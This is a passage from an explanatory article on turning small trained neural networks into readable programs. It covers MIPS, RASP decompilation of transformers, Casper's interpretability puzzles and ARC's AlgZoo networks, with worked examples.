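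MIPS next checks whether the hidden states encode bits or integers. If they form four clusters, two bits are enough to label them. MIPS tries every way of assigning the labels and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 assignments for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen, so this works only for a few bits. States that encode integers are regularly spaced. For example, the gaps between the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all multiples of 1.5, so subtracting 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5.

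MIPS then tabulates which code follows each combination of current code and input, and looks for a formula that reproduces the table. For bits, a formula always exists because one can list the cases that give 1, but MIPS also tries more compact forms. For integers, it tries a linear formula first and then searches through expressions of up to six symbols. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop.

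When the task was to add two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four tight clusters. The extracted program, with its variables renamed, amounts to this:

```
carry ← 0
for each pair of bits c, d, starting from the right:
    output c XOR d XOR carry
    carry ← 1 if c + d + carry > 1, otherwise 0
```

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. In the sum of 6 (0110) and 3 (0011), the first pair of bits from the right is 0 and 1, which outputs 1 and carries nothing. The second pair is 1 and 1, which outputs 0 and carries 1. The third pair is 1 and 0, which together with the carry outputs 0 and carries 1 again. The last pair is 0 and 0, so the carry becomes the output. The result is 1001, or 9.

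This is the schoolbook method in base two, and anyone can carry it out and see why it works. Michaud and colleagues also translated the program into Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, and proved it correct for all pairs of ten-bit numbers. The proof applies only to the program. Evidence that the network also uses a carry comes from its hidden states, which form the four clusters that an output bit and a carry bit would produce.

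### Correct programs that are hard to read

Some of the other programs are much less clear. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with five variables that start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. One of its lines, in different notation, is

b ← b − c − d − e + x + 480.

Given the inputs 5 and 3, this program correctly outputs 5 and then 8, but it is hard to see why. Once simplified, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The two versions are equally easy to carry out and differ mostly in their coordinates, as was the case for modular multiplication.

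The logical AND of two bits needs only the rule "output 1 if both bits are 1", but one line of the extracted program lists six separate cases. Working through them shows that the program also stores information about the previous pair of bits, although this information never affects the output. It resembles the redundant states that van Rossem and Saxe found. Deleting it would make the program easier to understand but would also leave out something the network may well do.

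### Which tasks MIPS solved

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when Michaud and colleagues gave it an example list of ten inputs with their outputs and three attempts. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, including binary addition and the parity of all bits so far. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. It was meant to show only that MIPS can find programs without having seen human code, not that MIPS is the better programmer.

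Many of the solved tasks are easy. In six, the network adds up the last few numbers, and in seven it returns the current input or an earlier one. The researchers had dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in all 30 failures the network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't extract its algorithm. MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

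Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, the hidden states were close to a grid of integers but noisy, so the table contained a few wrong entries. A person might still guess the rule from such a table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits exactly. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities that didn't fall into separate states. This happened when the task was to report which number had appeared most often so far.

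The choice of formulas also limits what MIPS can find. It failed to extract the running maximum, which the six-weight network described earlier can compute, possibly because MIPS's building blocks for integer formulas don't include a maximum.

The journal version, *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), presents MIPS as a proof of concept and leaves transformers and much larger networks to future work. Even on small tasks, MIPS explains a network it selected for being small, which is easier than explaining one trained for another purpose.

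### Networks built to become code

*Deep Distilling* (Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin, 2021) trains an essence neural network, a kind that is easier to turn into code, and then condenses its weights into a program with loops, nested conditions and intermediate variables. The software groups neurons that have similar patterns of connections and writes a loop for each group. If 50 neurons each compared one pixel with its right-hand neighbour, a single loop over the pixels could replace them.

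Blazek and colleagues report that the resulting code is equivalent to the network but usually orders of magnitude more compact. It also solved problems far larger than those in the training data. When a task had known rules, the method recovered them exactly. One harder task was maximum satisfiability, which means choosing true or false for each variable so that as many logical conditions as possible hold. No efficient exact method is known for such problems. The distilled rules resembled approximate methods that people devised, and performed as well or better. In *Distilling generalizable rules from data using Essence Neural Networks*, Lin suggests that machine learning could find rules of this kind in biological data.

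Code equivalent to the network is a better description of it than a Trepan tree, which only approximates its answers. But the result applies to essence neural networks, not to the ordinary ones most people use. Craven objected to special-purpose designs in 1996, arguing that a network with an unusual architecture or training method probably learns differently from a standard one. If the standard network does better on a task, explaining the special one still leaves the standard one unexplained.

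### Work since 2024

A conventional state machine's transition table needs a row or column for every possible input symbol, which is impossible when the inputs are arbitrary decimal numbers. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) extracts a type of machine that can handle very large or even infinite sets of symbols. This removes one obstacle to using state machines for numerical data, although the machine may still need many states.

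In their 2025 experiments, van Rossem and Saxe also trained a one-layer transformer on modular subtraction. Its hidden activity didn't show the clear merging of states they had seen in recurrent networks, but its attention pattern did. A transformer has no single hidden state that it updates after each symbol, so other researchers have developed separate methods for turning transformers into programs.

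*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) also uses clustering, but trains the network mainly as a means of producing an accurate transducer, a state machine that turns one string into another. The paper contrasts this with earlier work that used clustering to understand ordinary recurrent networks. The method alters the recurrent network and its training to make extraction easier, clusters the hidden states, and keeps the most common transition for each cluster and symbol. If the same symbol leads to different places from different members of a cluster, an algorithm splits the cluster.

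## How are transformers turned into readable programs?

Because a transformer has no single hidden state whose values can be grouped into the states of a state machine, researchers have looked for a programming language whose instructions resemble a transformer's parts. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used such a language to turn small transformers into programs of a few lines. Each transformer had been trained in the ordinary way on a single task.

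### A language shaped like a transformer

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) comes from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, the same three researchers who had extracted state machines from recurrent networks. A RASP instruction works on a whole sequence and produces a value for every position. Select marks, for each position, all the positions that satisfy some condition. Aggregate then averages a value over the marked positions. Element-wise operations apply one function to each position separately. This program reverses a sequence:

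```
flip ← select(key position = length − 1 − query position)
output ← aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The query position receives information from the key positions it selects. To reverse "hey", with positions numbered from 0, position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself and position 2 selects position 0, which gives "yeh". A position can also select several others. If every position selects all earlier ones, aggregating the numbers 1, 2 and 3 gives 0, 1 and 1.5.

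A select followed by an aggregate corresponds roughly to an attention head, and an element-wise operation to an MLP. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) uses this correspondence to compile RASP programs into transformer weights. Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the researcher already knows the algorithm. But studying compiled networks tells us little about what training produces, since a network that learned to reverse sequences from examples might do it quite differently from the two lines above.

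Some trained transformers stay correct on inputs longer than any they saw in training. This length generalisation is one reason to expect that they contain short programs. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that it happens when a short program in RASP-L, their dialect of RASP, solves the task. They wrote such programs for tasks including counting and copying sequences that have no repeated tokens. The idea is plausible because a rule like "find this token earlier in the text and output whatever followed it" works at any length. But even if a short program solves a task, a network that performs the task may not contain that program.

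### Networks trained for translation

One way around the problem is to train only transformers that are easy to translate. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) does this by restricting what each part of the network can do. In a Transformer Program, each head and MLP has its own slot in the residual stream for its result, whereas in an ordinary transformer these results can overlap. Each head reads one variable each for its queries, keys and values, and each position attends to exactly one position. The MLPs act as lookup tables. Training starts with probabilities over the possible choices and gradually makes the choices definite.

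A fixed procedure then converts the network into Python code with identical behaviour, which a programmer can step through in an ordinary debugger. One of these networks learned to recall the number that had followed a given letter earlier in the sequence. Its first head fetches the previous token. The Python code for this head lists a case for each position (position 2 uses position 1, position 3 uses position 2, and so on) rather than stating the rule "go back one position". Position 9 is an exception and uses position 0. A reader can guess the rule from these cases, but there is no case for position 10.

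Friedman and colleagues report that Transformer Programs perform about as well as standard transformers of similar size. They acknowledge that the restricted parts are less expressive, that longer inputs cause problems, and that the programs can be complicated.

The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Weights to Code*, restricts the network differently. Each position holds a list of single numbers. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another, and small MLPs do the arithmetic, usually on two numbers at a time. After training, software checks whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest number in a recent window. It then searches for a formula that reproduces each MLP and works backwards from the output to assemble a Python program. For example, it recovered XOR from a network trained to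 compute the parity of the last two bits.

This method did about as well as MIPS on the discrete tasks that both can handle. It also works when the network computes with continuous quantities, one of the cases where MIPS failed. However, its formulas are fitted to recorded inputs and outputs, so the Python program can differ slightly from the network, whereas a Transformer Program's code matches its network exactly.

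Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the restrictions could steer training towards different but equivalent programs. This helps someone who wants a particular kind of program, but it also means the program partly reflects the designer's choices, so Craven's objection to special-purpose networks applies again.

### Multiplying out a transformer

Huang and colleagues train GPT-2-style transformers by standard methods, rewrite each one as a very long program with exactly the same behaviour, and then shorten that program. The programs are written in D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP. Its select instruction gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and its aggregate instruction applies a softmax to those scores, as attention does in a transformer.

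A D-RASP program starts with two variables, the token and the position number at each place in the input. The network adds the token's vector to the position's vector, so its first attention scores are products of two sums. Huang and colleagues expand each product, just as (a + b)(c + d) expands into ac + ad + bc + bd. This gives four scores for each head: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a select instruction with its own matrix.

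These matrices are easier to interpret than the network's weights. A coordinate of the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own, but each row and column of a token-with-token matrix corresponds to a token. For example, the entry in row 7 and column 9 might measure how strongly a 7 attends to a 9.

A network with one layer and one head translates into a 13-line program. Four select instructions produce the attention scores, and two aggregates average the tokens and the positions. One element-wise operation represents the MLP. Five lines, called projections, turn the variables into scores for the next token, and a softmax turns the sum of these scores into a prediction.

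Layer normalisation is an obstacle to this expansion. It divides each vector by its spread, which depends on the whole vector, so the contributions of the token and the position can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace the division without noticeably changing the network's behaviour. If the replacement is exact, they can prove that the D-RASP program and the network always give the same output. If it changes too many answers, the method fails. Baroni and colleagues gave the assumption some support in 2025 by showing that language models can adapt to such a replacement with little loss of performance, although the models needed further training.

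The translated program grows very quickly with depth. Each head produces a new version of every existing variable, so four heads turn two variables into ten, counting the originals. Huang and colleagues also try to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the total to 20. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten, so two variables become 20,000 after four layers.

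The number of lines grows faster still, because each head needs a select instruction for every pair of variables. With one layer and four heads, the program has 56 lines. With four layers, it has 16,201,616, of which 16 million are select instructions in the last layer (four heads times 2,000 squared). Without splitting the MLPs, the same formula gives 331,700 lines for four layers. Both four-layer programs would describe the network correctly if the assumption about normalisation holds exactly, but they would be too long to be of much use to a reader.

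### Cutting the program down

Most of these lines are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues identify them by attaching an adjustable switch to each connection in the network. Turning a switch off ablates the connection by fixing its signal at a constant. An optimisation procedure sets all the switches together, penalising both disagreement with the original network and the number of connections left on. It also adjusts the constants so that the pruned network matches the original as closely as possible.

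Huang and colleagues prune the program in stages, without ever writing out all 16 million lines. They first remove whole connections between heads and MLPs, each of which corresponds to many lines of the program. They then separate what is left into individual paths and prune those, and finally prune individual select instructions. Different penalties give programs of different lengths. They count a decompilation as successful if a program has a match accuracy of at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that does. An input counts as a match only if the program agrees with the network on every token of the answer.

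The remaining matrices contain thousands of numbers, so the software tries to replace each matrix with a named pattern from a library. The patterns include "the same token", "one position earlier" and "every third position". A similar library for MLPs has functions such as "keep only the largest entry". The software keeps a named pattern if the program still agrees with the network often enough. When nothing in the library fits, the matrix or function stays unnamed in the program, and a person has to work out what it does.

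### Two programs with every step named

One of the tasks was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The translations of 56 and 16,201,616 lines both came from networks trained on this task, and both shrank to the same three lines:

```
a1 ← aggregate(all positions so far, token)
scores ← a1, ignoring markers
prediction ← softmax(scores)
```

The input has a marker at the start and a separator at the end, so "banana" becomes eight tokens. At the separator, the first line gives a share of 3/8 to a, 2/8 to n and 1/8 to b, with 1/8 for each marker. The second line discards the markers and uses the other shares as scores, so the answer is a. The programs gave the same answer as the two networks on 99% and 100% of test inputs. The length of the exact translation therefore depended almost entirely on the size of the network and hardly at all on what the network had learned. (That also bears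 on whether a program of millions of lines is an algorithm at all.)

Copying a sequence in which no token repeats takes seven lines. In simplified notation, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from a two-layer network is:

```
1. s1 ← select(key position = query position − 1)
2. a1 ← aggregate(s1, token)
3. s2 ← select(key's a1 = query's token;
               if the query is a marker, key's a1 = start marker)
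4. a2 ← aggregate(s2, token)
5. scores1 ← a2, ignoring markers
6. scores2 ← a small fixed preference for the end marker
7. prediction ← softmax(scores1 + scores2)
```

Suppose the sequence is 1 3 4 2. The first two lines label each position with the token before it:

```
token:  start  1      3  4  2  separator
a1:     start  start  1  3  4  2
```

The start marker has nothing before it, so it can only select itself. The program then produces one token at a time, and each output becomes part of the input for the next step:

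| Latest token | Line 3 selects positions where a1 is | Line 4 retrieves | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | start marker | start marker and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | separator | end marker |

In the first row, two positions match, so a2 is half start marker and half 1. Line 5 ignores the marker, which leaves 1. In the last row, line 4 retrieves only the separator, which line 5 also ignores, so the small preference in line 6 is enough to end the sequence.

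A person can work through this program in a minute or two. Running the network by hand on the same sequence would take about two million operations, or eight months at ten seconds each. The program is also easy to understand because it looks up the current token in the original sequence and outputs the token that follows it. With the named patterns in place, it agreed with the network on 94% of test inputs.

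The program also shows why the tokens must not repeat. Given 1 3 1 4, it outputs 1 and then finds two positions that follow a 1, one holding 3 and the other 4. Both receive the same score, so the scores don't determine which token comes next. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to copy longer random sequences of two symbols, where such ties are unavoidable, and none of the networks generalised to longer inputs.

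When tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens can't, a transformer can copy a sequence by matching two tokens instead of one. Huang and colleagues extracted programs for this task from two points in a single training run. The earlier program compares the current token and the previous token separately and adds the scores. The later one combines three neighbouring tokens into one variable with thousands of possible values, then matches on that. The network copied almost perfectly at both points, so the change in its algorithm could not have been detected from its accuracy.

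### Steps without names

Few of the extracted programs consist entirely of named steps. Across the programs that Huang and colleagues published, the software found a named pattern for 34% of select instructions, 30% of projections and 19% of MLP operations. The rest are matrices of numbers, or functions that a reader can study only by feeding them inputs.

Some of these programs are still fairly easy to interpret. The program for sorting numbers has five lines, and its only select instruction uses an unnamed matrix with more than 20,000 entries. A heat map of the matrix shows that each number attends most strongly to numbers slightly larger than itself. Given 10 15 4 9, the program starts with the smallest number, 4, then moves to 9, 10 and 15 in turn, and stops when no larger number is left. "Go to the next larger number" is a good summary of the matrix, but it is a person's interpretation,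 and anyone executing the program as written would have to look up the entries.

The program for counting has a matrix that maps 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to the largest number in the vocabulary. It gives the right answers, and a reader can see the pattern at once, but the program looks up each successor in this table rather than adding 1.

Another program checks brackets that can be nested up to four deep. The first of its four lines computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. An unnamed function then determines which symbols may come next. Huang and colleagues fed it examples and worked out that it allows a closing bracket if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal. It allows another opening bracket if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times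 the share of the start marker.

That last condition makes sense because the start marker occurs exactly once. The network has access only to proportions, but it can use the marker's share to convert them into a count. After four opening brackets, their share is 4/5 and the marker's is 1/5, so the excess has reached the limit and a fifth isn't allowed.

Similar tasks don't always give similar programs. The program extracted for brackets nested up to two deep, which should be easier, has nine lines and gives unequal weights to opening and closing brackets. The program for a depth of twelve has 14 lines, some of which correct errors made by others. There is no program for a depth of three, because that network didn't satisfy the assumption about normalisation.

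### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained networks on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as all strings with an even number of a's. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens and test inputs up to 150. For each task, they chose the network that did best on longer inputs:

| | Generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
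|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Parity, binary addition and copying with repeated tokens were the only algorithmic tasks on which no transformer generalised. Other researchers had extracted short procedures for parity and binary addition from recurrent networks, so which algorithms can be extracted depends on the kind of network as well as the task.

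Huang and colleagues tested additional networks on the algorithmic tasks, including snapshots from partway through training. None of the 18 that did poorly on the longest inputs could be decompiled. Ten of these are snapshots from only two training runs, so the result is weaker evidence than 18 separately trained networks would provide. Still, it fits the proposal by Zhou and colleagues that length generalisation goes together with short programs.

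Five formal languages in the table have no program, so the connection isn't perfect. One is the set of strings of 0s and 1s without three 0s in a row. The network for it made no errors on strings of up to 150 symbols, but its answers depended on the real layer normalisation, which D-RASP can't express. A short description of what the network does may exist in a language other than D-RASP.

Another of the five languages contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. Theorists had predicted that transformers would have trouble with this language, because C-RASP, a dialect that computes only counts and yes-or-no values, can't define it. (Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted version of D-RASP defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP.) The network still scored 100% on long strings, but Huang and colleagues suspect that their test strings were too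 easy to reveal its errors.

The claim that no network was decompiled unless it generalised also has exceptions. Huang and colleagues trained ten more networks for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting point. For one task, finding the majority in three interleaved strings, two of the ten networks could be decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. For copying in reverse, nine could be decompiled but only eight generalised. For copying with unique pairs, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled. Some of these mismatches may come from the 90% cut-offs, but they make the link between generalising and being decompilable a strong tendency rather than a rule.

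Networks that fail on long inputs might also be hard to decompile simply because the program has to reproduce their mistakes. It has to match the network at all lengths up to 150, and a short program for the task won't make the same mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect up to 50 tokens and mostly useless beyond 100. When the program only had to match them up to 50 tokens, the method could decompile three of the six. In the other three, replacing layer normalisation brought match accuracy to nearly zero. These three apparently get the right answers in a way that the method can't simplify.

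### From a matching program to the network's own

In the abstract of *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang and colleagues describe their results as the most direct evidence so far that "Transformers internally implement simple RASP programs". In the lay summary, they write "some Transformers", which fits the results better.

The evidence is much stronger than a comparison of outputs. Each attention step in a program comes from a particular head, and before the naming step its matrix comes from that head's weights. The programs are also fairly stable. For 17 of 21 networks, every pruning run with a match accuracy above 90% kept either a subset or a superset of the published program's connections. The ten networks for the most-frequent-letter task had seven different sets of connections after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. This suggests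 that the program captures something the networks share, regardless of which heads carry it out.

But pruning looks only for a program that is sufficient to reproduce the answers. If two heads do the same job, the penalty on connections favours removing one of them, and the program then describes only the other. The procedure also adjusts constants and refits some MLPs to keep the answers the same, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. An extracted program can therefore be right about the steps it includes and still omit others that the network uses.

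A program that passes the 90% threshold may still differ from the network on up to one input in ten, and the network could use a different mechanism on those inputs. Huang and colleagues also apply the threshold before they put in the named patterns, which make a program more readable but can make it match the network less closely. After this step, two of the 22 published programs fall below 90%, one for counting at 86% and one for interleaved majority at 80%.

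There is a good case that the network implements a simple program when it finds the most frequent letter or copies unique tokens, because every step has a name and the steps follow the network's own connections. The case is weaker when most of the computation happens inside an unnamed function. The four-line bracket program shows what information the network collects and where it makes the decision, but people inferred the decision rule by studying examples.

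Bakalova (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, limits the claim to "a controllable setting of small models and simple tasks". The largest of these networks had four layers, and the method assumes that a model represents positions the way GPT-2 does, which most recent language models don't. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text requires so much grammar and factual knowledge. They find it more plausible that language models contain small programs for particular tasks. The copying program is one candidate, since its two attention steps form an induction head, which other researchers had already found in real language models.

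## Why do some very small networks yield no short program?

Researchers usually choose which networks to explain, and they tend to pick tasks with a neat solution, such as modular addition or copying a sequence. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, suspected that this made the field look more successful than it was. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and challenged people to find the rule behind the labels in each network's training data. He had made up both rules himself so that solvers couldn't pick a problem that suited their methods, as he explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023).

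Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first puzzle in about 24 working hours. Its network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, and the rule depended on one particular picture. Images very similar to it or very different from it belonged to class 1, and those in between to class 0. They found detectors for this picture and "anti-detectors" for its opposite in the network, and Casper counted the result as a clear win for interpretability. They spent about as long on the second puzzle but never found its rule.

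### A rule the network never learned

The second network is a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. There are 12,769 possible pairs, as in modular addition with p = 113. Casper trained it on half of them, and it gives the right label for 98.6% of all pairs. The labels came from this rule:

```
z ← 0
if x² < 200·√y, add 3 to z
if y² < 600·√x, subtract 2 from z
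r ← remainder when the whole part of x·√x is divided by 8
add r − 5 to z
if y < 133 − x and z < −3, add 5.5 to z
label ← 0 if z < 0, otherwise 1
```

For x = 16 and y = 10, z becomes 3 and then 1. The product x·√x is 64, which leaves no remainder, so z drops to −4. The next line raises it to 1.5, and the label is 1. When x is 16, the label is 1 for every y from 2 to 48 and 0 otherwise. When x is 17, the remainder is 6, and the label is 1 for every y from 3 upwards. In a picture of the labels with one row for each x, the remainders produce irregular stripes and the square roots produce curved edges.

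Heimersheim, posting as StefanHex (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, reported that the pair had understood how the network assigns labels. They began by fixing the shares in every attention head at their averages, which left 92.9% of the answers unchanged. With fixed shares, the vector that enters the MLP is a constant plus one vector for x and one for y. Only two directions in this 128-dimensional sum mattered much. The MLP has 1,024 neurons, but on this account they do little more than check whether the totals along both directions pass a threshold:

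```
f ← F1[x] + F2[y]
g ← G1[x] + G2[y]
label ← 1 if f and g both pass their thresholds, otherwise 0
```

F1, F2, G1 and G2 are lists that each have one entry for every possible input, 452 numbers in all. Anyone who has the lists can run this program in under a minute, since it takes only two additions and two comparisons. But the lists come without a formula, so a reader can't tell why the entry for 16 differs from the entry for 17. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had memorised the shapes in the picture in compressed form instead of learning Casper's rule.

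Training could lead to this because the remainder step, though it looks hard to learn, depends only on x. The network was trained on about 56 pairs for each x, which is plenty for learning one number that serves the same purpose without computing x·√x. This may also help explain why the network reproduced the stripes so well and made mistakes only near the curved edges, which Casper considered an open question. Near an edge, the network must estimate where the label changes from the training pairs on either side.

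Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account with causal scrubbing. They replaced activity in parts of the network with activity from other inputs wherever their account implied that this shouldn't matter. For example, if f misses its threshold, the value of g should make no difference. With all of these replacements made at once, performance was still about 94%. This is good evidence for the two filters and the AND that joins them, but it doesn't test how the network computes f and g from x and y, which they checked separately on a few examples.

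Casper's rule gives the same answer as the network on 98.6% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for the program with the four lists, so match accuracy alone would have favoured the rule. But nobody has found the rule's square roots or remainders in the network.

The filters may not fully explain the network either. Another researcher later found that four of the 1,024 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce 98.7% of the network's answers. Each of the four handles part of the picture, such as the right-hand end of certain rows. On this reading, the network encodes a pattern for each row, such as "0 at first, then 1", and locates the crossing points only roughly. The same researcher found that agreement with the original network rose to 98.9% when two of the eight attention heads worked normally and only the other six had fixed shares. Attention therefore seems to do more than add noise, contrary to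 what Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected.

### Interpolation and program induction

Casper took the second puzzle as a warning about the whole field. Casper argues that hand-picked successes have encouraged the belief that networks fundamentally do program induction, meaning that training leads them to something like the rule that produced the data. If they mostly interpolate instead, handling new cases by blending what they have learned about nearby ones, researchers shouldn't expect to find anything like the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition in them.

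He supports this view with the difficulty of interpreting networks outside the laboratory and with neural tangent kernel theory, which says that very wide networks can behave like a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples. He therefore expected "very limited amounts of progress" from attempts to understand realistic networks thoroughly. He also became less hopeful about "microscope AI", the idea that people could learn about the world by studying what a network has learned. Even a perfect description of the transformer would not have revealed the rule behind its data.

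Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a loss for interpretability. They had wanted to know what the network was doing and had found out most of it. They also doubted that Casper's rule would help anyone predict the network's behaviour. That doubt seems too strong, because the rule predicts 98.6% of the answers. But the rule can't predict which 180 or so pairs the network gets wrong, or what happens when someone changes the network's internal activity. Casper accepted their solution and marked the puzzle as solved, with an asterisk.

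The solvers are right that an explanation of a network should describe the network. Casper's broader claim needs more than one example, because he deliberately chose an awkward rule and the network could train on half of all possible inputs. Interpolation and program induction can also occur in the same network, since a pattern for each row is a kind of procedure even if the network finds the crossing points by interpolation. A network can also move from memorised strings to a general procedure during training, as van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks did.

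### The second-largest of two numbers

A network can also be hard to describe when the rule for its task is simple. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The networks ARC's researchers had studied longest take a list of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. A person would go through the list, keeping track of the two largest numbers so far. The networks are recurrent, with a single layer of ReLU neurons, and choose the position with the highest score.

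The smallest one has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to point to the smaller. After studying it, ARC's researchers built a version by hand that is always right:

```
u ← 0, v ← 0
for each input x, update both neurons at once:
    u ← ReLU(v − u + x)
    v ← ReLU(u − v − x)
score of the first position ← u − v
score of the second position ← v − u
```

Suppose the inputs are 3 and 1. After the first input, u is 3 and v is ReLU(−3) = 0. After the second, u is ReLU(0 − 3 + 1) = 0 and v is ReLU(3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, which holds the 1.

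This always works because, for any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) equals a, so each step replaces the difference u − v with x minus the old difference. After two inputs, u − v is the second number minus the first, so the whole network amounts to one subtraction. The result is also the score of the first position, and it is positive exactly when the first number is smaller.

The trained version has 10 parameters and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs. With its neurons rescaled, its weights have the same signs as the hand-built version's, but most differ in size. Its ReLUs divide the plane of input pairs into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second position's score minus the first's is a₀·x₀ − a₁·x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and both coefficients are positive. In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove that every answer is right. The other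 two contain the line where the inputs are equal, and there the coefficients differ by about one part in 2,048. The mistakes therefore lie in two thin slivers beside that line.

### Estimates and surprise

ARC calls the figure of one in 13,000 a mechanistic estimate because it follows from the weights by deduction. The usual way to estimate accuracy is to run a network on a sample of inputs and assume that the rest are similar. ARC treats a mechanistic estimate as an explanation of why the network performs well, though some explanations are very poor. For instance, without looking at any weights, one could estimate that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time.

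ARC grades these estimates in two ways, and the more practical one compares an estimate's error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimate for the 10-parameter network passes easily, because a handful of operations gave a result that would have taken tens of thousands of samples. *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports that ARC had reoriented its research that year around outperforming random sampling.

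The stricter test is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each of these outputs could have gone either way, so the total surprise is 256 bits, one for each output. An explanation should reduce this total, but it has a cost of its own, because every coincidence it relies on is also surprising:

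total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

If someone notices that the last gate is an OR, specifying this takes one bit, since it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so each of the 256 results carries 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total falls to about 107 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half. Checking this takes another 22 bits, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pattern of ANDs and ORs. Since "A or not A" is always true, no surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

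The same method gives about 40 bits of surprise for the 10-parameter network. Checking the signs of the parameters, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in absolute value, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds another 4. The two near-equalities add 11 bits each, because a match to one part in 2,048 (2^11) would be unlikely by chance. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the optimisation used to select the network, also measured in bits. Its researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, although they didn't measure the optimisation separately.

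According to ARC, a lookup table is a good enough explanation under surprise accounting if no other explanation has lower total surprise. The four lists in Casper's transformer could therefore be a good enough explanation, unless someone finds a pattern in them that is shorter to state than the entries it replaces.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The network with four neurons, which takes lists of three numbers, has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every region separately would have added too much surprise, so the researchers used approximate symmetries to handle several regions at a time. Their estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC regards the network as "more-or-less" understood. The researchers also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

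The next network they studied in depth has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, reads lists of ten numbers, and is 95.3% accurate. Each neuron is either on or off at each of the ten steps, which gives 160 switches and up to 2^160 combinations. Most of these never occur, but checking the rest one by one would still take more bits than the weights contain.

ARC's researchers therefore looked for neurons with a recognisable job, and found four that form an almost separate circuit. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, it works like this:

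```
for each input x, update all four neurons at once:
    n2 ← ReLU(n2 + n4)
    n4 ← ReLU(x − n2 − n4)
    n6 ← ReLU(n2 − x)
    n7 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)
```

If all four start at zero, the list 3, 8, 5 gives these values:

| After input | n2 | n4 | n6 | n7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest input, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds it. Together they compute a running maximum in the same way as the six-weight network described at the start. (If every number so far is negative, they give zero.)

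Neuron 7 measures how far the latest input is below the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the input just before the latest one. In the last row, neuron 7 shows that the maximum is 3 larger than the latest input, 5. Neuron 6 shows that no input is larger than 5 once the 8 is left out, so 5 is the second-largest.

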